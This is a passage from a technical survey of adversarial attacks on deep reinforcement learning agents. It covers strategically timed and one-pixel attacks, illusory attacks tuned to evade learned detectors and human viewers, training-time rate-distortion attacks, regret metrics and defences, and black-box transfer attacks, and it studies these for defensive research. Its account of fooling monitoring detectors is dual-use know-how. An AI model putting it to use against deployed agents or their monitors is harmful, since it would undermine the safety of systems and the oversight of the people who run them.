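An attack can also be less visible than another on one measure and more visible on a second. On DreamerV3's walking task, Wang and colleagues gave every attack the same L∞ limit. Two rival attacks were MAD, which computes a new perturbation for each frame, and UAP-RL, which adds the same one to every frame. MAD's images looked more like the true ones, with a structural similarity of 0.75 against 0.66 (identical images score 1). But unlike UAP-RL's, MAD's perturbation flickered, scoring 9.1 for change between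 frames.

### Choosing when to attack

In Pong, a wrong move matters when the ball is about to reach the paddle and hardly at all when it is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this to design the strategically timed attack. An episode of L steps offers 2ᴸ ways of choosing which steps to attack, far too many to search, so they proposed a simple rule. The attacker measures how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite,

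c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

and attacks only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. For a DQN victim, the probabilities again come from a softmax of the Q-values. If a CartPole policy gives "push right" a probability of 0.60, c is 0.20, and if it gives 0.97, c is 0.94. With β = 0.5, the attacker would leave the first state alone and attack the second. In an attack, the attacker perturbs the image so that the victim's least preferred action becomes its most preferred.

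Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them.

The threshold β has to suit the task, because c measures the victim's confidence, not how much return it could lose. The delivery robot, for example, chooses between a corridor worth 5 and a bridge worth 10, but turning on the bridge gives −20. A softmax of its Q-values gives c = 0.987 at the first decision and almost exactly 1 on the bridge. With β = 0.9, the attacker alters only the first observation and sends the robot into the corridor, for a return of 5. With β = 0.99, the attacker waits, then alters one observation on the bridge to make the robot turn, for a return of −20.

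An attacker can also learn when to attack. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a second agent, the "antagonist", decides at every step whether to perturb the observation and which wrong action to cause. The same paper describes an attack that uses knowledge of the task and needs to target only one or two steps.

Some goals require the attacker to perturb every observation. In the enchanting attack, also from Lin and colleagues, the attacker uses a model that predicts future frames to plan a route to a chosen state, then perturbs each observation to keep the victim on that route. When the chosen state was fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the frames harder to predict.

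Even a rare attack needs constant access, because the attacker has to read every state and work out the victim's action preferences to apply the timing rule and decide whether to attack.

### One pixel in six frames

*Minimalistic Attacks* limits both the number of pixels changed and the number of frames attacked. For each attacked frame, a genetic algorithm searches for pixel positions and values. It keeps ten candidates, queries the victim to score them, then combines and mutates the best ones, using at most 400 queries. A candidate's score is the probability of the best alternative action minus that of the original action. The search can stop once a score is positive, because the victim's choice has then changed.

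The timing rule uses the entropy of the action probabilities,

ζ = −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log m

where m is the number of actions. This is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when the victim is sure. The attacker strikes when ζ falls below a threshold. The two CartPole states above have ζ = 0.97 and ζ = 0.19, so this rule would also pick the second.

In Breakout, changing one of the 7,056 pixels in a frame lowered the return of all four tested agents by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels lowered a DQN agent's return from 10,000 to 0. The smallest attack changed one pixel in each of about six frames of a Breakout game, roughly 1% of the frames, and lowered a DQN agent's return from 224 to 13.7. A PPO agent's return fell sharply after 27 attacked frames.

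These attacks are tiny only by the measures they restrict, such as the number of pixels changed. The chosen pixel can take any of 256 values, so a small L∞ limit would rule out most of the changes. The share of frames attacked is also hard to interpret, because a successful attack makes the agent lose a life and shortens the game, so six attacked frames make up a larger share when the agent does worse.

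### What counts as an attacked step

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called SHIFT, in which the attacker replaces frames with realistic false ones from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In the game Freeway, one version, SHIFT-I, cut an ordinary DQN agent's score from 34 to 12 when the attacker steered the victim at every frame, and to 6 when the attacker steered it at only 25% of frames. However, between those frames the attacker kept showing false ones that continued the invented sequence, so the victim saw false observations for nearly the whole game even in the 25% attack. With another version, SHIFT-O, the victim sees the true frames between attacks, and its score was 1 when every frame was attacked and 20 when 25% were.

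The timing of an attack also matters when the victim has memory. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four Dreamer-family agents on 20 control tasks, perturbing every frame, only the first or second half of the episode, or every nth frame. Early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful. An early attack can leave a false memory that keeps affecting the agent after the attack stops.

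### Small changes that break the rules

A change too small to see can still reveal an attack if it makes the observations inconsistent with each other. CartPole's steps are 0.02 seconds apart, so a cart moving at one unit per second should advance 0.02 units per step. Suppose the true positions are 0.10 and then 0.12, and the attacker adds 0.01 to the first and subtracts 0.01 from the second. The victim receives 0.11 twice, so the cart appears to stand still while its velocity reading is 1. A victim with a model of the cart's motion can detect this mismatch.

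Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turned this idea into a formal limit on the attacker. Let ρ be the probability distribution of the victim's histories, its sequences of observations and actions, when nobody interferes. Let ρ_ν be the distribution under attack rule ν. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares them:

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) = Σ ρ(τ) log [ρ(τ) / ρ_ν(τ)]

where the sum runs over all histories τ. The attacker picks the ν that minimises the victim's expected return subject to KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ κ. (Franzmeyer and colleagues write the threshold as ε and call the result an ε-illusory attack, but it is unrelated to the limit on the size of a perturbation.) In a perfect illusory attack the divergence is exactly zero. The histories then look the same with and without the attack, and no statistical test on them can do better than guessing.

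Their smallest example has one step and two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim observes the state and picks an action. Without an attack, its expected return is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0, but over 300 episodes the victim would see the first state about 200 times instead of 100. A perfect illusory attacker always lies in the first state and lies half the time in the second. The victim then sees the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. This hides the attack but makes it less damaging, since the victim's expected return is 1/6 instead of 0.

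In CartPole, the attacker needs only to mirror the starting state and run a simulator. If the pole starts out leaning slightly right, the attacker reports the same lean to the left. The attacker then feeds the victim's actions into a simulation that started from this false state, and shows the victim the simulated readings. The victim sees itself balancing the pole while the real one falls over. The false readings may be far from the true ones, but they are exactly as likely as real ones because CartPole's starting states are distributed symmetrically.

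Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the victim a detector that had learned the environment's normal dynamics. The detector adds up signs of abnormality over an episode, and they tuned it to flag about 3% of unattacked episodes. They also used reinforcement learning to train illusory attacks, with a penalty for observations that depart from the expected next state. The table shows average returns and, in brackets, the share of episodes that the detector flagged. The two learned attacks can change the rescaled observations by at most 0.2 in L2 norm.

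| Task | No attack | Learned attack (2021) | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 5.9 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Conventional attacks remained detectable under a tighter size limit. With a limit of 0.05, one left the CartPole victim with 485 of its 500 points, but the detector still flagged 87% of episodes. A learned illusory attack with the same limit reduced the victim's score to 12.9 points, and the detector flagged 1.5% of episodes.

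Only the perfect version of the attack is guaranteed to be undetectable. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the learned attack's threshold to this particular detector and used an approximation of the divergence. CartPole's mechanics are deterministic, so a victim with an exact simulator could detect any reading that violates them. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of the normal episodes but none of the illusory ones, a difference that a better detector might pick up.

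Ten people also watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and marked the ones that seemed to show a different system from an introductory video. They marked 34% of the unattacked clips, 32% of the illusory ones and 81% of the ones under the 2021 attack. With so few people, and CartPole clips only ten frames long, the study is weak evidence that people can't notice illusory attacks at all. It is better evidence that illusory attacks are much harder to notice than the 2021 attack.

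Other detectors, such as Wu and colleagues' AD3, monitor the victim's behaviour. AD3 compares the agent's current action probabilities with those learned as normal. A perfect illusory attack would also pass this test, because the histories in Franzmeyer and colleagues' definition include actions. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) had already used an information-theoretic measure of stealth for attacks that alter the agent's actions.

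An illusory attacker has to control everything the victim observes to stay hidden. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim receives no outside reward signal in deployment, since a sudden lack of reward could reveal the attack. Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that a single true observation would also expose it, so one independent sensor may be enough to detect it. They also say the method does not scale to images, which is why their own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model. When a car approaches a crossing, one version, SHIFT-O, erases the pedestrian, which keeps the scene close to the truth but makes the pedestrian vanish between frames. The other version, SHIFT-I, shows the car already past the crossing, which is consistent with the earlier false frames but far from the truth.

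### Hiding the environment instead of the attack

Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, consider a victim that knows it is under attack and knows the attacker's method. Their rate-distortion attack takes place during training and limits how much the victim can learn about the environment's true dynamics.

Let X be the true transition function, which the victim knows only as a set of possibilities with prior probabilities. Let Y be the transition function that the victim experiences in training. The attacker chooses the probabilities P(Y | X) to minimise the mutual information

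I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

while keeping the average cost of turning X into Y within a budget B. H(X) measures the victim's uncertainty about X before training, and H(X | Y) what remains after it. Rate-distortion theory studies the same trade-off in data compression, where a coarser copy carries less information about the original.

Suppose a CartPole victim assigns equal probability to its real controls being normal or reversed. If the attacker always trains it on the opposite of the real controls, a victim with this information can undo the swap. If the attacker instead chooses the training controls by coin toss, the victim learns nothing about the real ones. Lu and colleagues contrast their random attack with deterministic ones that a victim can reverse, but a deterministic attacker who always used normal controls in training would reveal just as little.

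Their small example has three states in a ring and a discount factor of 0.9. Staying in state 2 earns 0.95 per step, and no other move earns more than 0.2. In environment X₁, the actions "left", "right" and "stay" do what their names suggest. In X₂, "right" keeps the agent in place, "left" moves it right and "stay" moves it left. Each environment is the true one with probability 1/2, and the attacker shows each with probability 1/2 whichever is true, so I(X; Y) = 0.

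The victim's best policy, according to Lu and colleagues, is to go "left" in states 0 and 1 and "stay" in state 2. In X₁ this is nearly optimal. In X₂ "stay" pushes the victim out of state 2 and "left" brings it back, so it goes back and forth for small rewards. The average regret, the value lost compared with the best policy for the true environment, is 3.84, or 44.3% of the optimal value. (These figures appear to come from a calculation stopped early. Staying in state 2 forever is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5, where they give 8.658. Solved exactly, the same policy has a regret of about 4.3, or 45%.)

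### What "invincible" assumes

The word in the title is based on a theorem that the victim's regret is at least m · Pₑ, whatever defence it uses. Pₑ is the probability that the victim's best guess about X is wrong, and m is the smallest loss from following any policy other than the best one for X. In the three-state example, Pₑ is 0.5 and m is 0.77, so the theorem guarantees a regret of only about 0.39, roughly a tenth of the reported loss. The rest comes from the details of the example.

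The theorem also requires the victim to be uncertain. If the victim already knows the dynamics, or has some training data that the attacker could not alter, the attacker can hide little or nothing. The attacker must also control every signal that could reveal X. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues shuffle the names of three states but leave the rewards unchanged. Each state-action pair has its own reward, from 1.0 to 3.3, so a victim that knew the reward table could identify the true states and undo the shuffle.

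The most restrictive assumption is that the victim settles on a policy after training and never revises it. In the three-state example, every action leads to a different place in X₁ and X₂, so the victim can tell from the first true transition in deployment which environment is real. A victim that started with "stay" in state 2 and then switched to the right policy would lose 1.47 in X₂ and nothing in X₁, an average of about 0.74 instead of 4.3. The CartPole experiment has the same weakness. Its two possible environments differ by a fixed offset in the readings, including −0.3 radians on the pole's angle. Since every episode starts with the pole within 0.05 radians of upright, the first reading in deployment would show whether the offset was there.

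## Adversarial regret: measuring the damage

The usual way to measure an attack is to compare the victim's return with and without the attacker, as Venkatesh and colleagues do when they test their defence. Behzadan and Hsu call the difference adversarial regret:

R_adv(T) = R_nominal(T) − R_perturbed(T)

R_nominal is the return of the unattacked agent up to time T, and R_perturbed is the return of the same agent under attack. T can be the end of the episode or any other horizon the tester chooses.

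The choice of T affects the regret. Suppose an attacker makes a CartPole agent drop the pole after eight steps. At T = 8, the agent has 8 points with or without the attack, so the regret is zero. The regret then grows by one point per step and reaches 492 at T = 500, the maximum episode length. Without that limit, it would keep growing for as long as the unattacked agent kept the pole up.

Behzadan and Hsu also define an adversarial budget, which can limit how many readings the attacker changes in an observation, how many observations the attacker changes, and the probability of changing each observation. Unlike ε, the budget doesn't limit the size of a change.

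### Resilience and robustness

Behzadan and Hsu define resilience as the smallest number of perturbations that causes the greatest possible loss, and robustness as the greatest loss an attacker can cause with at most δ_max perturbations. High resilience is therefore good for the victim, while a high value for robustness is bad. Ilahi and colleagues repeat both definitions, but their procedure for resilience ends by averaging the "adversarial return", while Behzadan and Hsu average the cost of the perturbations.

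An agent can fail because a slightly altered observation makes it choose the wrong action, or because a few wrong actions lead to states it can't recover from. To measure the second weakness separately, Behzadan and Hsu assume that every perturbation forces the lowest-valued action, so their attacker only has to decide when to intervene. A real attacker would probably need more perturbations, because some would fail.

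The attacker learns this timing by reinforcement learning. It observes the true state and the action the victim is about to take. It loses 1 point for each intervention, and at the end of the episode it receives the maximum score, 500, minus the victim's score. If it intervenes seven times and the pole falls after nine steps, it earns 491 − 7 = 484. This calculation uses the maximum score instead of the victim's actual unattacked return. If a victim normally scored 450, the attacker would receive 50 points for damage it didn't cause.

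To measure robustness, Behzadan and Hsu penalize the attacker δ_max points for each intervention beyond the limit. With a limit of five, the penalty for the sixth is 5 points instead of 1. As written, this rule discourages the attacker from exceeding the limit but does not prevent it. If five interventions cause a loss of 224 points and eight cause a loss of 491, the attacker gains 267 points from the extra three and loses only 15 in penalties.

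### The CartPole benchmark

Behzadan and Hsu tested three CartPole victims: a DQN agent, a PPO2 agent (PPO2 is an implementation of PPO) and an A2C agent, which learns a policy and a value estimate together. They trained a DQN attacker against each for up to 100,000 steps. The third column of the results table is 500 minus the regret, which is how long the attacked episodes lasted if the unattacked victim always scores 500.

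| Victim | Perturbations per episode | Average regret | Steps until the episode ended | Regret with five perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 | 8.9 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 9.5 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 | 11.8 | 224 |

About seven to nine perturbations destroyed nearly all of a 500-point return. That is less than 2% of the steps in a normal episode, but the attacked episodes were so short that the attacker perturbed 74% to 81% of their steps. Most of the perturbations came at the start. Behzadan and Hsu say this contradicts Lin and colleagues' assumption that attacks work best near the end of an episode, but every perturbation has to come early when an episode lasts only nine steps.

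The three victim agents differed little when the attacker could make unlimited perturbations. A limit of ten made no difference because the attacker needed fewer. With a limit of five, the agents differed widely, with the DQN agent keeping 37.5 points and the A2C agent 276. Behzadan and Hsu conclude that DQN is the least robust of the three and A2C the most.

That ranking may not hold for the algorithms in general, for three reasons. The figures for five perturbations come from the attackers' training, not from separate test episodes. The DQN victim trained for only 100,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for A2C and a million for PPO2. And the attacker used the DQN victim's own Q-values but had to calculate Q-values for the other two from their estimates of state value, so it may have identified the worst action more accurately for some victims than for others.

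These were white-box experiments. Behzadan and Hsu also propose a black-box version, in which the attacker first imitates the victim to estimate its Q-values. The attacker then trains against the real victim in the victim's training environment, so it still needs interaction access and a working copy of the victim. An owner testing their own agent has both, but an outsider may have neither. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) assumes that attackers generally can't use the training environment.

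### How the attacker's training affects the result

Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge that their attacker may not learn the best attack. A badly trained attacker uses more perturbations than necessary, which makes the victim look more resilient than it is. With a fixed number of perturbations, it does less damage than it could, so the victim also looks more robust. If an imperfect attacker needs eight perturbations, the true minimum for that kind of attack is eight or fewer, so the measurement is an upper bound on resilience, although Behzadan and Hsu call it a loose lower bound.

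Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) call the same difference the "performance gap" in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 2,328 attackers against each defence in each environment, because learned attacks are sensitive to their settings. These were 1,296 versions of PA-AD, 600 of the learned attack from 2021 and 432 of an attack that learns the victim's Q-values. Testing eight defences on three simulated robots took about 33,000 processor-hours, not counting the victims' training. One defence, WocaR-RL, trains the agent to prefer actions with a good worst-case value. On HalfCheetah, the agent's return fell from 5,666 to −89 under attack, a regret of 5,755.

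The same defence did much better in Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*. Their WocaR agent scored 4,148 on HalfCheetah against a PA-AD attacker trained for 500 episodes, whereas Andam and colleagues' WocaR agent scored 51 against their PA-AD attackers. The two groups trained their own victims, so the attackers may not explain the whole difference. But Belaire and colleagues' Hopper results also suggest that 500 episodes were too few, because WocaR scored 2,387 under PA-AD and only 1,510 under MAD, which attacks each step separately. With the same size limit, a fully trained PA-AD attacker should do at least as much damage as MAD, so either the training was too short or the limits were different.

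Mathematical proofs can bound the regret from above without any attacker. Andam and colleagues correct a constant in the theorem behind SA-PPO, and prove that the regret is at most

[2 / (1 − γ)²] · max |R| · D

where D is now the average change that the attack causes in the victim's action probabilities, over the states the victim normally visits. For CartPole, the correction raises the number in front of D by only 1%, so the bound is as loose as before. For most agents, the true worst-case regret therefore lies somewhere between what the best known attacker achieves and a limit too high to be useful.

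### Victims of unequal skill

Suppose one victim's return falls from 100 to 50 and another's from 500 to 300. The second looks more vulnerable by regret, which is 200 against 50, but the first loses a larger share of its unattacked return, 50% against 40%. An owner choosing between them would take the second in either case, because it scores six times as much under attack. An untrained cart-pole agent that always drops the pole after eight steps has almost no regret, because an attack can hardly lower its return.

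The same problem appears in real tests. The table shows four of the HalfCheetah agents that Andam and colleagues trained, each facing the most damaging of the three types of attack. Radial is an older defence that trains the agent on a worst-case version of its usual objective. The two new RaC methods strengthen the defence during training whenever estimated regret exceeds a chosen share of the return.

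| Training method | No attack | Worst attack | Regret | Share of return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 26 | 0.6% |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 181 | 3.6% |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 3,728 | 2,175 | 37% |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 5,755 | 102% |

Radial has by far the lowest regret, but RaC-SA had higher returns both with and without an attack. Training for lower regret did not reliably help either. When Andam and colleagues lowered the tolerated loss for RaC-Radial from 20% to 10%, its return under one attack fell from 4,680 to 888.

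### What normalising can fix

Dividing the loss by the unattacked return adjusts for differences in scale between tasks, but the result depends on where zero falls on the scale. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a fall from the top to the bottom is a loss of 200%. If a designer gave every agent 1,000 extra points per episode, a fall from 100 to 50, a 50% loss, would become a fall from 1,100 to 1,050, a loss of less than 5%, without any change in behaviour.

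Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, avoids this by measuring the loss against a fixed minimum score:

impact = (unattacked score − attacked score) / (unattacked score − minimum score)

In Pong, an attack that left the agent with a score of −20.8 had an impact of 0.995. In the Atari game James Bond, a perturbation computed from the victim's network had an impact of 0.451, while a simple change in brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.913. This difference is a further reason to treat the damage from any one attack as a minimum estimate of what an attacker could do.

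The formula needs a lowest possible score, and a task like HalfCheetah has no obvious one. More importantly, a single ratio can't show how well the agent performed before the attack or how well it performs under it, so a tester should also report the returns with and without the attack.

### Attacks that regret misses

Normalising the regret doesn't help when the return does not fall, as with the CartPole agent steered to balance left of centre. The regret can be negative if the attacker's target policy earns more than the victim's. To measure this kind of attack, a tester needs the distance between the victim's behaviour and the target policy, or the attack success rate.

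A backdoor also causes no regret until someone activates it. Suppose a trigger appears in one CartPole episode in 10,000 and makes the agent drop the pole after eight steps. The average regret is about 0.05 points, too small to notice among ordinary variation in scores, but it is 492 points in the episode with the trigger. The tester has to measure regret separately with and without the trigger, and has to know the trigger to measure the regret it causes.

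An attacker who doesn't know the victim's reward can't calculate the regret or train directly to increase it. Behzadan and Hsu's attacker, for example, needs the victim's score at the end of each episode. But an attacker without this information can still do damage, and an evaluator who knows the reward can measure the damage afterwards.

### Regret as a training objective

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to have little regret. For a policy π and an attack rule μ, they compare the value without the attack, V^π, with the value under it, V^{π,μ}, and look for the policy that achieves

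min over π of max over μ of (V^π − V^{π,μ})

On its own, this objective can favour a bad policy. Suppose the delivery robot loses 10 points whenever it takes the corridor. On the bridge, it earns 10 by going straight and loses 5 by turning. The attacker can falsify only the observation on the bridge. The bridge therefore has a regret of 15 and the corridor has none, so the objective favours the corridor, even though the robot scores higher on the bridge with or without an attack.

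Finding the worst regret also means searching through every possible attack rule. Belaire and colleagues therefore use an approximation, cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER):

C(z) = R(z, a) − min over s near z of R(s, a) + γ E[C(z′)]

Here z is the observation, a is the action the policy takes, and s ranges over the true states that the attacker could have disguised as z. At each step, the agent compares the reward it would earn if z were true with the lowest reward the same action could earn in a nearby state, and it adds up these differences over time. This doesn't require an attacker during training.

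CCER includes only immediate rewards, so it can miss delayed damage. In CartPole every step earns 1 point, so CCER is zero for every policy and the agent can't learn from it. Belaire and colleagues report a milder version of this problem in Pong, where most steps earn nothing. Under a trained attacker, their DQN-style agent, RAD-DRN, scored 14, and the PPO version, RAD-PPO, scored 20.1. A third version, RAD-CHT, trains against a series of increasingly capable attackers.

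They also tested these agents against the strategically timed attack on a simulated highway. Without an attack, all the agents in the table scored about 22.

| Defence | Attempts that changed the victim's action | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radial | 5% | 4.2 |
| WocaR | 12% | 6.6 |
| RAD-DRN | 40% | 9.9 |
| RAD-PPO | 10% | 18.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 60% | 20.1 |

The attacker changed RAD-CHT's actions most often but harmed it least. RAD-CHT had learned to stay in situations where a wrong action does little damage, while Radial had learned to resist changes to its actions but lost most of its score when an attack succeeded. The table comes from a small set of examples, but it shows that a low attack success rate does not guarantee low regret.

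On Hopper, RAD-PPO scored 2,783 under MAD, compared with 2,401 for Radial and 1,510 for WocaR. In the Atari game Bank Heist, a trained attacker lowered RAD-PPO's score from 1,340 to 1,301 and WocaR's from 1,220 to 1,207. WocaR had the lower regret, although RAD-PPO scored higher both with and without the attacker.

RAD's advantage was smaller against PA-AD, an attacker that plans ahead. In tests by Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, RAD scored 2,403 on Hopper and WocaR 2,387, and WocaR was slightly ahead on Ant. Their newer method adds an explicit term for the unattacked return, so the agent can't keep its regret low simply by earning little when it isn't attacked. It also estimates which true states an attacker would most likely have disguised as the current observation. On Walker2d, another simulated robot, its best version scored 4,931 under PA-AD, compared with 3,864 for RAD.

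*World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains motion planners, uses a similar term for a different measure. Its "reference-relative adversarial regret" is the score of a fixed reference planner minus the score of the planner in training, both under the same attack. Suppose an attack lowers the score of the planner in training from 100 to 70 and leaves the reference planner with 60. The adversarial regret is 30, but the reference-relative regret is −10 because the planner in training did better than the reference. The comparison helps in training because it partly cancels differences in difficulty between scenes.

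### The learner's regret and the attacker's own

In learning theory, regret usually compares a learner with the best possible policy instead of with its own unattacked performance. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, subtracts the best policy's total loss from the learner's. A learner has this kind of regret even when nobody attacks it, because it makes mistakes while learning. ("No-regret" learners are those whose average regret per round tends to zero, which doesn't mean that an attacker can't harm them.)

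The two kinds of regret are related. If R* is the best policy's return, then

R_adv = (R* − R_perturbed) − (R* − R_nominal)

so adversarial regret is the increase in the learner's regret that the attack causes. Suppose the best CartPole policy earns 500, and a half-trained agent earns 300 normally and 250 under attack. Its regret as a learner is 250, and the attack is responsible for 50 of that. The regret that Lu and colleagues report for their rate-distortion attack is also a comparison with the best policy.

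An attacker that learns also has regret. In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) attack contextual bandits, which are a simpler kind of learner. In each round, the bandit reads a description (the context) of several options, picks one and receives a reward. Its choice does not affect the next round. A service that recommends films could work this way. The attacker alters the contexts before the victim reads them. It observes the true contexts and the victim's choices but not the rewards, so it trains a surrogate by inferring which rewards would explain those choices.

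For each attack, the attacker sets three weights: how hard to push the victim towards a bad option, how normal the altered context should look, and how smoothly the perturbations should change from round to round. Finding good weights is itself a bandit problem, in which the attacker's own regret is what it loses by not using the best weights every time. Telikani and Gandomi prove that this regret grows more slowly than the number of attacks, apart from a term for the surrogate's errors, which they estimate at no more than 4 over 200 attacks. Low attacker regret means that the attacker quickly learned to choose its weights well, but the victim may still have lost little, because even the best weights may achieve little against a robust victim.

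With 200 attacks in 5,000 rounds, a victim designed to resist corrupted data had a regret of 673. This is the learner's regret, so it includes mistakes the victim would have made without the attacks. The theory in the paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If the experiments used the same scale, the 200 attacked rounds can account for at most 200 of the 673. The rest would have to come from ordinary mistakes or from the lasting effect of the false contexts on what the victim learned. Telikani and Gandomi measure steering separately, by how often the victim picks the attacker's target option. Under their attack, the victim picked it 47% to 55% of the time, depending on the budget, compared with 21% to 33% under the best rival attack.

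## Attacking without the victim's parameters or its environment

An attacker who lacks the victim's parameters can compute a perturbation from another network's gradients and show it to the victim. If the perturbation also fools the victim, it has transferred. The attacker might train the other network in the victim's environment, copy it from the victim's outputs when queried, or build it from intercepted signals.

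### Surrogates trained in the victim's environment

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* tested transfer on four Atari games. In one version, the attacker knew the victim's learning algorithm and settings and trained a surrogate the same way from different random parameters. In the other, the attacker did not know the algorithm and used a surrogate trained with a different one.

FGSM perturbations did the most damage when the attacker had the victim's own parameters, less with a surrogate trained by the same algorithm, and least with one trained by a different algorithm. Even attacks using a different algorithm significantly lowered the return in most games, especially at larger ε. Under an L1 limit, they usually did nearly as much damage as attacks using the victim's parameters. The fake ball in Pong, for example, might fool any agent that tracks the ball, whichever algorithm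 trained it. All the agents shared one network architecture, so the tests did not cover attackers who guess the architecture wrong.

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) found that more than 70% of the perturbations designed for one Pong-playing DQN also affected a second DQN. But the second network had learned from the first one's stored experience, which an outsider would not normally have.

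The two-phase attack that Ilahi and colleagues describe used transfer from a replica against a DQN agent that was still learning. The attacker trained a losing policy by rewarding it with the reversed game score, and trained the replica on the victim's own observations, actions and rewards. The victim soon did worse than an unattacked agent and kept losing. The attacker needed interaction access to train the losing policy, read access to train the replica, and write access to the victim's observations.

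Transfer can also fail. *Execute Order 66* (2022) describes poisoned training data meant to make a Breakout agent misbehave. When the attacker computed the poison from a separate agent's gradients, the victim did not learn the intended misbehaviour. The paper suggests this was because the two agents were at different stages of training and had started from different parameters, and it proposes designing the poison against many agents at once. According to *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, perturbations may transfer poorly because the surrogate's gradients may not match how the victim makes decisions, and because a perturbation can fit the surrogate too closely. An attacker who has only a surrogate must try perturbations on the victim to find out which ones transfer.

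### Querying the victim

An attacker who can query the victim can estimate its gradient directly. For input number i, the estimate is

[J(s + δeᵢ) − J(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

where eᵢ changes only that number and δ is a small step. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) applies this to controllers for hybrid delivery vehicles. Their inputs contain so few numbers that the queries cost little. If the attacker cannot query the controller, the paper's alternative is a surrogate trained in the same environment.

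In principle, an attacker can query the victim without access to its environment, but the attacker needs several responses for the same time step. A CartPole agent acts every 0.02 seconds, and the attacker would need eight responses before each action. A live robot normally receives one observation per step, so the attacker would probably need a copy of the victim to query on demand.

The attacker can also query the victim in advance. In one attack by Xiao and colleagues, the attacker records the victim's Q-values for a set of observations, trains a copy to reproduce them, and then computes the gradients from the copy.

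*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that learn from images, using three learned models. One estimates the victim's return under attack, another generates perturbations, and a world model simulates the environment. Training alternates between the return estimator and the generator. On Atari games and simulated robots, the attack significantly lowered returns with far fewer environment interactions than earlier methods. The world model reduces the attacker's need for the environment, but the attacker still needs some access because the world model must first learn from real interactions.

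### Imitating recorded behaviour

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, assume that the attacker can watch the victim but cannot query it, run its environment or know how it was trained. They recorded 500 episodes of trained agents playing CartPole, Pong and Space Invaders, and trained a network to predict an agent's next action, or its next ten, from its recent observations and actions. For DQN agents, the network predicted single actions with 93% accuracy in CartPole, 97% in Pong and 86% in Space Invaders.

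The attacker used FGSM or PGD on this copy to compute perturbations, then added them to the victim's observations. In CartPole, these perturbations changed the victim's action more often than random noise of the same size. But in all three games, they lowered the score barely more than noise did. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier researchers should have compared their attacks with noise.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their attacks became less effective as an episode went on. They attribute this to the copy being trained only on states that a competent agent visits. Once an attack pushes the victim into unfamiliar states, the copy no longer predicts the victim's behavior well.

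They also used the copy for a "time-bomb" attack, which perturbs a single observation to change an action several steps later. With ε above 0.7, it succeeded more than 70% of the time, even against agents trained with algorithms other than the one the attacker had copied. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.7 allows an obvious change to the image. If success means only that the later action was different, some successes may be incidental, because a game that takes a new course usually leads to different actions.

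A copy is more useful to an attacker who also has the environment. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, trained copies of CartPole agents on 1,000 to 5,000 observed steps, including the rewards, and then in a replica of the environment. They repeated the attack from their CartPole benchmark, using the copy's Q-values in place of the victim's. The last column shows how often FGSM perturbations computed on the copy changed the victim's action in a separate test.

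| Victim | Steps observed | Average regret | Actions changed by FGSM per 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 490.7 | 175 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 486.4 | 3 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 490.9 | 156 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 487.2 | 22 |
| PPO2 | 5,000 | 490.2 | 174 |
| PPO2 | 1,000 | 477.6 | 75 |

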